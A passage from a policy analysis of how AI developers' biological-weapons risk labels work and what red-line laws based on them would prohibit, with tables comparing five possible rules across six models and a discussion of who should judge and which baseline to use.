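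The rule that explained the spread of the first-tier label doesn't obviously justify the switch. Under that rule, a cutoff of 1% means that missing a dangerous model does about 100 times as much harm as an unneeded label. For the cutoff to rise to 50%, the two would have to be equally harmful. An unneeded label may well do more harm at the higher tier, since its filters block more research. But missing a dangerous model would also do more harm, because the weapons could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse.

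A high cutoff makes more sense for OpenAI, since Critical means stopping development. Anthropic's position is harder to explain this way because it had already accepted the main drawback by restricting biology on Fable 5.

### Whether both tiers are now uninformative

Nearly all recent flagship models are over the first threshold and under the second, so knowing both results does little to tell them apart.

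However, a label that requires strong evidence can be informative from its first use. If 4 of 20 models are dangerous and the developer labels only one, which is certainly dangerous, the other 19 include 3 dangerous models. The chance that an unlabelled model is dangerous therefore falls only from 20% to about 16%. Even so, the label provides about 0.12 bits of information, compared with about 0.03 bits for a precautionary label on 18 of the 20.

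The demanding label is more informative, but it misses three of the four dangerous models, so making the safeguards depend on it would be much less safe. Anthropic avoided most of that problem by adding the safeguards without the label. This arrangement is reasonable as long as it lasts, but the policy requires the wider protections only once a model crosses CB-2. For Mythos 5 and its successors, the protections are voluntary, and the company could withdraw them without breaking its rules.

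### The cost of declaring too early

The history of the first tier is the best argument for Anthropic's caution about the *label*. If Anthropic had labelled Mythos 5 CB-2 because it couldn't rule that out, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 would almost certainly have inherited the label. Within a year or so, CB-2, like the first tier, might have come to mean "recent and capable", and Anthropic would have needed a CB-3.

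Overclaiming could also do harm outside the company. Hostile governments would learn which weights are worth stealing from a published finding that a model can replace a world-leading weapons specialist. Anthropic wrote in June that it didn't think such actors were prioritising attempts on Mythos 5. There is no evidence that a label would change their priorities, but a guess about a model's abilities isn't enough reason to take that risk.

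Excess caution also hinders scientists, as the launch of Fable 5 showed. But in that case the filters hindered biologists, even though the model had no CB-2 label. This is a reason to build more precise filters, and only weak evidence about whether Anthropic should have called the model CB-2.

These arguments justify not announcing that a model *has* crossed the threshold, but they don't justify reporting only that it is "below". Anthropic could say that it can't rule out CB-2, as it did for the first tier with Opus 4, and its description of Mythos 5 came close to that. By September the summary said only that the company held its judgement "with some uncertainty", so readers can't tell whether that means 5% or 45%.

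### What would count as crossing

The faults that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 may not last. In its November announcement, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, which is evidence against a general inability to produce new ideas. Biology may still be harder for them because a new biological design needs experiments, whereas a physicist can check a derivation on paper, so the models get much less feedback on their biological ideas. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 should stay below CB-2.

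Anthropic hasn't said what evidence would change its verdict. It treats the marks on the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. Scores of 4 from several experts would be an obvious sign that the verdict should change, but with panels this small, Anthropic would have to decide beforehand how many experts must agree. Otherwise it could treat the first 4 as an outlier, just as it could have dismissed the chemist's score of 0 for Mythos 5.1.

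## What a red line tied to these labels would prohibit

A law that banned every model with a first-tier label would remove almost every recent flagship from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with the default model for free ChatGPT users. It would not affect open-weight models whose developers had published no label. Banning only higher-tier models would currently remove nothing. A legislator who wants a result between these two has to decide what conduct to forbid, whose evidence to accept and what to compare a model with. The international texts on AI red lines do not settle most of these questions.

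### What the red-line texts forbid

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and wrote a red line that describes the harm directly. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should make anyone substantially better able to "design weapons of mass destruction" or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. A strict reader could conclude that a red line about designing weapons doesn't cover the first-tier labels, which are mostly about helping a beginner make a weapon that somebody else designed long ago. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic when the scientists presented the proposal to them.

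Two months later, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments don't mention biological weapons. Each company sets its own thresholds for when a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, with input from governments where appropriate. It promises not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risk below its threshold. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, called these thresholds "red lines" in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

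The words "unless adequately mitigated" mean that a company may release a dangerous model only if its safeguards are good enough. The commitments also require that someone be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The companies' definitions for biology barely allow this because they depend on adjectives such as "significant".

The next day, in a statement published with *The Seoul Declaration* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the European Union listed a model's ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons as one possible severe risk. This wording does not cover help to a state's weapons programme. The ministers planned to work out shared thresholds with companies and researchers, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

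The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, combines the two approaches. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, asking governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. These would build on existing treaties and companies' voluntary commitments, so that every advanced developer is held to the same thresholds. The organisers don't endorse any particular line, but one of their examples is a ban on deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". This wording has no adjective to limit its scope, so read literally it could cover a model that explains a textbook.

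The organisers also cite companies' own assessments as a reason for urgency, writing that leading developers place their newest models on a "medium" (Anthropic) to "high" (OpenAI) spectrum of biological risk. But when the campaign began in September 2025, OpenAI had applied its High label only as a precaution, to models it couldn't show were below the High threshold. The campaign treated that label as a finding that the models were high-risk.

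The most detailed text from 2026 is The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which summarises a meeting of 76 experts in London. They discussed strictly forbidding AI systems from giving answers with "information or instructions that can assist malicious actors" in developing these weapons. Every model in use would probably violate such a ban. Even Claude Opus 4 gave substantive answers to nearly one in ten of *BioTIER*'s risky questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for almost six in ten.

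Several participants preferred to extend existing treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, through court rulings. This would avoid years of negotiation over a new and possibly weaker treaty. But unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors of its own, so a favourable ruling would not settle who checks the models.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council to start with narrower agreements, such as a ban on *using* AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Such a ban would not require a threshold or a label.

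### Five rules and six systems

These texts suggest at least five rules that a legislator could write:

1. No company may release a model with a first-tier label.
2. No company may release such a model without a set list of safeguards.
3. No company may release a model that it has placed in the higher tier.
4. No company may release a model that exceeds a set uplift in an outside trial.
5. Nobody may use an AI system to help make a biological weapon.

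The table applies the rules to the three models that got the first labels, to Claude Mythos 5.1, to the unlabelled Claude Haiku 4.5, and to a leading open-weight model whose developer has published no label. For rule 2, the list contains only filters against biological misuse. For rule 4, the limit is twice the success rate of people working without the model on laboratory tasks like those in the Boston trial.

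| | 1. First-tier label | 2. Label without safeguards | 3. Higher tier | 4. Uplift above 2 | 5. Weapons use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Banned | Allowed, but see the contractor gap | Allowed | No outside result | Allowed |
| ChatGPT agent | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | No outside result | Allowed |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Banned, if an alert counts | Probably allowed | Allowed | No outside result | Allowed |
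| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | No outside result | Allowed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No outside result | Allowed |
| Open-weight model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No outside result | Allowed |

**A ban on labelled models** would prohibit nearly every recent model from the companies that publish labels. Of the 18 recent releases whose status is clear, only Haiku 4.5 would be allowed. The ban would treat Opus 4, which Anthropic could neither clear nor find dangerous, the same as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic judged to be over the threshold. It could also push people who lost access to Claude towards open-weight models, and no open-weight model tested in *BioTIER* refused even half of the risky questions.

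A ban limited to models that the developer has *found* to be over the threshold would exempt Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Deep Think. Of the six systems, only Mythos 5.1 would remain banned. Such a ban would not last long, because it would depend on the developer's choice of verb. Anthropic could have avoided it by writing "we treat" instead of "we judge", as it had done for Mythos 5 three months earlier.

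**A safeguards rule** would ban none of the six on paper, because the developers of the labelled models all announced some protection. It would matter when a company failed to do what it had promised, as with the gap in Anthropic's contractor filters. Whether that gap broke the rule would depend on whether giving contractors access counts as a release, which the law would have to define.

The result also depends on what the list requires. If it had also required weight security at SL3, the level that Zach Stein-Perlman thought the labelled models of 2025 needed, ChatGPT agent and Deep Think would both have failed. He put OpenAI only slightly above SL2, and Google claimed no more than SL2. Opus 4 might have passed, depending on whether the law accepted Anthropic's exception for certain insiders.

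For open-weight developers, a rule requiring safeguards is close to a ban. They can't secure weights that anyone may download, and they can't make users keep the filters on. They would have the strongest reason of any developers to publish no label, because this rule imposes no obligations on developers of unlabelled models.

A ban on higher-tier models would prohibit nothing today, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have placed a model in a higher tier. Developers would also control when the ban started to apply.

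**An uplift limit** is the only one of the five that could remove an unlabelled model for being dangerous. But no one can yet apply it to any of the six models, because no outside trial has measured the uplift from one model on its own. The Boston trial tested a group of models together and estimated that they made success 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose that result had been for one model. A regulator going by best estimates would allow it, because its best estimate is below the limit of 2. The model would also pass if the regulator had to prove it was over the limit, but it would fail if the developer had to prove it was under, because the range extends above 2. Assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was roughly a 14% chance that the true figure was above 2. For the whole range to fall below the limit, a trial with the same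 best estimate would have needed about 520 people instead of 153.

The choice of task would also affect which models are prohibited. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 in Anthropic's own planning trial would put it over the limit, but that trial graded written plans, and AI seems to help far more with those than with laboratory work.

**A ban on weapons use** would not remove any of the six models and would apply equally to all of them. Using the open-weight model to work on a weapon would be as illegal as using Mythos 5.1 to do so. It would be hard to prove what the person was doing, though. Nathan Paxton argues in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) that biological tools serve good and bad purposes so equally that using one reveals almost nothing about intent.

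In its five misuse cases, Anthropic had to infer intent from details such as the pathogen, the institution and whether the user had hidden their identity. Paxton mentions an easier case that Google reported, in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon. Nobody would see either kind of case if the user ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

Mistakes about intent can do serious harm. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to biological weapons. He adds that earlier control efforts even considered restricting breweries, because their equipment can serve both peaceful and weapons purposes. Still, a use ban would restrict legitimate biology less than a ban on capable models would. Its main weakness is that it mostly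 works after someone has started on a weapon, whereas the labels are meant to trigger protection beforehand.

### How a ban changes the labels

The table assumes that developers would keep labelling models as they do now. Under a ban they almost certainly wouldn't.

Under the rule that explained how the labels spread, a developer that considers a missed label 100 times as bad as an unneeded one labels any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a label means losing the model, an unneeded label might become 50 times as bad as before. A missed label would then be only twice as bad as an unneeded one, and the cutoff would rise to 50 / (50 + 100), or about 33%.

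Take a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous:

| | Expected cost of labelling | Expected cost of not labelling | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label requires safeguards (c = 1) | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Label |
| Label means a ban (c = 50) | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | No label |

Every model with a chance between 1% and 33% would lose its label. If the safeguards came only with the label, these models would lose their safeguards too. The stricter law would then leave the public less protected from the models developers are unsure about. Opus 4 could easily have been one of them.

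The 33% cutoff also overstates how willing developers would be to label their models. The formula includes the loss from a ban only when the model turns out to be harmless, but a company loses its revenue either way. If the company counts that loss in both cases, labelling brings a certain loss of 50 and not labelling brings an expected loss of 100p, so the cutoff rises to 50%. If the company also expects to bear only half of the harm from an attack, its expected loss from not labelling is 50p, which can never exceed 50, so it would gain nothing by labelling even a model that it knew to be dangerous.

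A ban would make the few labels that remained more informative, because each would mark a model that its own developer thought quite likely to be dangerous. It would also give companies much more reason to pay for tests that might clear a model. For a model with a 60% chance of being dangerous, a perfect test saves an expected 0.4 when the label only requires safeguards, and 20 when it means a ban. Developers have largely stopped running expensive uplift trials on their top models, and a ban could make those trials worth the money again.

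A company that already plans to release a model without a label has no commercial reason to run a trial that might get the model banned. It could skip the trial, or choose one too small to detect a risk.

### Who would decide

A company shouldn't have the last word on a label that would cost it the model. The red-line texts suggest several other judges.

IDAIS would have developers "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems won't cross the red lines. National regulators would enforce common requirements, and developers' access to global markets would depend on an international audit of their country's regulator. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a later proposal, also has developers make their case to domestic authorities. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggest combining national licensing with an international body modelled on the International Atomic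 Energy Agency. This body would develop standard audits and verify compliance itself. Anthropic also thinks third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are good enough.

In many cases, whether a red line prohibits a model would depend on who has the burden of proof, which IDAIS places on developers. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, and a regulator with the same evidence couldn't have shown that it was above. Opus 4 would therefore have been illegal if Anthropic had the burden of proof and legal if the regulator had it. An outside judge would improve matters mainly by considering how much each possible mistake would harm the public, whereas a company considers the harm to itself.

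Experts at the London meeting discussed a market of private certifiers. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, and licensed organisations would work out the technical criteria and check models against them. A company that failed could lose its licence to operate. The Future Society cites UL Solutions, which certifies product safety, as evidence that such a system can work at scale.

A certifier can test a product's safeguards much as an engineer checks whether a fuse blows, by sending it test questions and seeing whether the filters respond. It has no equally dependable test for uplift, meaning whether a model gives beginners serious help. If developers could choose and pay their own certifier, a lenient one would attract more business, so a government would do better to assign certifiers.

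The same experts strongly supported compulsory testing by bodies fully independent of the industry. They also wanted developers to make tamper-proof records of a system's abilities and limits before releasing it. Such a record would stop a company from quietly changing its claims later, but it wouldn't show that the original claims were true.

Separating the label from the ban would also help. The developer could still label a model at a low level of doubt, which triggers safeguards, while an outside body would require stronger evidence to ban it. If a label brought a 10% chance of a ban, its expected loss would be 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6. The cutoff for labelling would then be 6/106, or just under 6%, which is much closer to today's 1% than to 33%.

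The cutoff would stay at 1% if the label had no effect on who gets investigated. IDAIS proposed that developers register all models above certain levels of computing power or capability, and a government could use such a register to choose which models to investigate. Computing power only has to be hard to hide for this purpose, so it doesn't matter that it is a poor measure of danger.

Choosing a judge is harder in an agreement between countries. Lewis writes that in talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A treaty based on existing labels would have a similar effect, even if unintended. It would cover the models labeled by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are all American companies, but would place no obligations on a developer elsewhere that had published no labels.

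Lewis thinks that an agreement without China would be of limited value, and that neither China nor Russia seems willing to discuss the risks seriously. In September, a month after he wrote, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The channel could help after something goes wrong, but it doesn't limit what either country's companies may release.

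### Which tools to compare a model with

Any rule about uplift needs a baseline, meaning the tools the comparison group can use. The baseline can be fixed at a certain year or updated as better tools become available. This choice can matter as much as the limit itself in determining whether a model breaks the rule.

In a hypothetical case, a beginner with the tools of 2023 has a 5% chance of completing a difficult task. Four models then come out, each making success 1.5 times as likely as the one before. A law bans any model with an uplift above 2.

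| Release | Beginner's chance of success | Uplift over the tools of 2023 | Uplift over the best model already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 11.3% | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 16.9% | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 25.3% | 5.1 | 1.5 |

A red line measured against a moving baseline would permit all four models, even though the beginner's chance has risen fivefold, while one measured against a frozen baseline would prohibit every model from the second onwards.

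A law that uses the frozen baseline can also ban a model without improving safety. Suppose the fourth model is open-weight, so nobody can recall it, and a fifth is released that is exactly as helpful. Measured against the 2023 baseline, the fifth model's uplift is 5.1, so the law bans it, but the beginner can still get the same help from the fourth. A moving baseline gives the fifth model an uplift of 1, which correctly shows that it adds no further help.

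A frozen baseline measures how much the danger has grown since a certain year, while a moving one measures how much banning a particular model would reduce it. The moving baseline also creates a bad incentive. Once one company releases a powerful model without safeguards, everyone else's models appear to add less danger, so the most careless developer's release loosens the legal limits on the others.

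Companies already compare their models against different baselines. According to the definitions listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), Amazon used other publicly available research and tools, a baseline that changes over time. Anthropic used a fixed baseline from 2023, and OpenAI used one from 2021.

Anthropic's current policy is less definite than its old one. The 2023 baseline for CB-2 is only an example in a footnote, and the definition of CB-1 gives no baseline. A legislator who copied CB-1 into law would have to add one, and that choice would determine whether many models were prohibited.

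Freezing the baseline would probably put more of the six systems over the line. Haiku 4.5 came close to Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold on one long virology task, and leading open-weight models have probably overtaken the first labelled models in general ability. Both might exceed an uplift of 2 compared with the tools of 2023, although no trial has tested this. As models improve, even small, cheap ones would eventually exceed the uplift limit if the baseline stayed frozen, making the limit as indiscriminate as a ban on labelled models.

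A frozen baseline is also harder to use in a trial. Some of the answers people find online now come from AI, so searching the internet in 2026 differs from searching it in 2023. Researchers could give the comparison group saved web pages and an old open-weight model, but the result would depend on how well they had recreated conditions in the earlier year.

A legislator could use each baseline where its mistakes would do the least harm. A frozen baseline would be reasonable for deciding which models need safeguards, because safeguards are a fairly small burden even when applied to models that add little. A ban is a heavy burden, so it should depend on what a model adds to the tools people already have. A series of models that each add a little could still escape the ban, but they would at least have safeguards.

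### Whether an imperfect line is better than none

Defenders of label-based rules can accept nearly all of these problems and still want the rules. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, opens with the question of how many hot days make a heatwave. There is no natural answer, but a health service needs a number to act. Every threshold treats some nearly identical cases differently, but people still use thresholds because they turn a continuous scale into a decision.

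Waiting for a better measure also has drawbacks. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards aren't enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. A trial large enough to measure one model's uplift precisely would take months, and the developer would probably release a stronger model before the results came out. The companies' first-tier definitions are already similar, so negotiators could use them as a first draft.

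The best argument for using the labels is that they make a rule easy to enforce. To punish a company for releasing a labelled model without filters, a regulator would only have to show that the company published the label and that the filters weren't running. It wouldn't have to prove anything about uplift, and the company could hardly dispute its own label. The experts in London made a similar suggestion about loss of control, that regulators should mainly measure whether companies keep to the safety policies they have already written.

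The case for requiring safeguards on labelled models is convincing. Under such a rule, a mistaken label does the company fairly little harm, so it can keep labelling models that it merely can't rule out as dangerous, and the label stays useful even though the law depends on it. The case for banning labelled models is much weaker. The label is useful only while developers apply it honestly, and a ban would give every developer a reason to stop doing so.

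As long as labels are voluntary, a developer can avoid the safeguards rule by not testing its model or not publishing the result. The law would therefore also have to require every developer above a certain size, including those that release their weights, to test its models and publish a verdict on the first-tier threshold. "Not reached" would be an acceptable verdict, as it was for Haiku 4.5.
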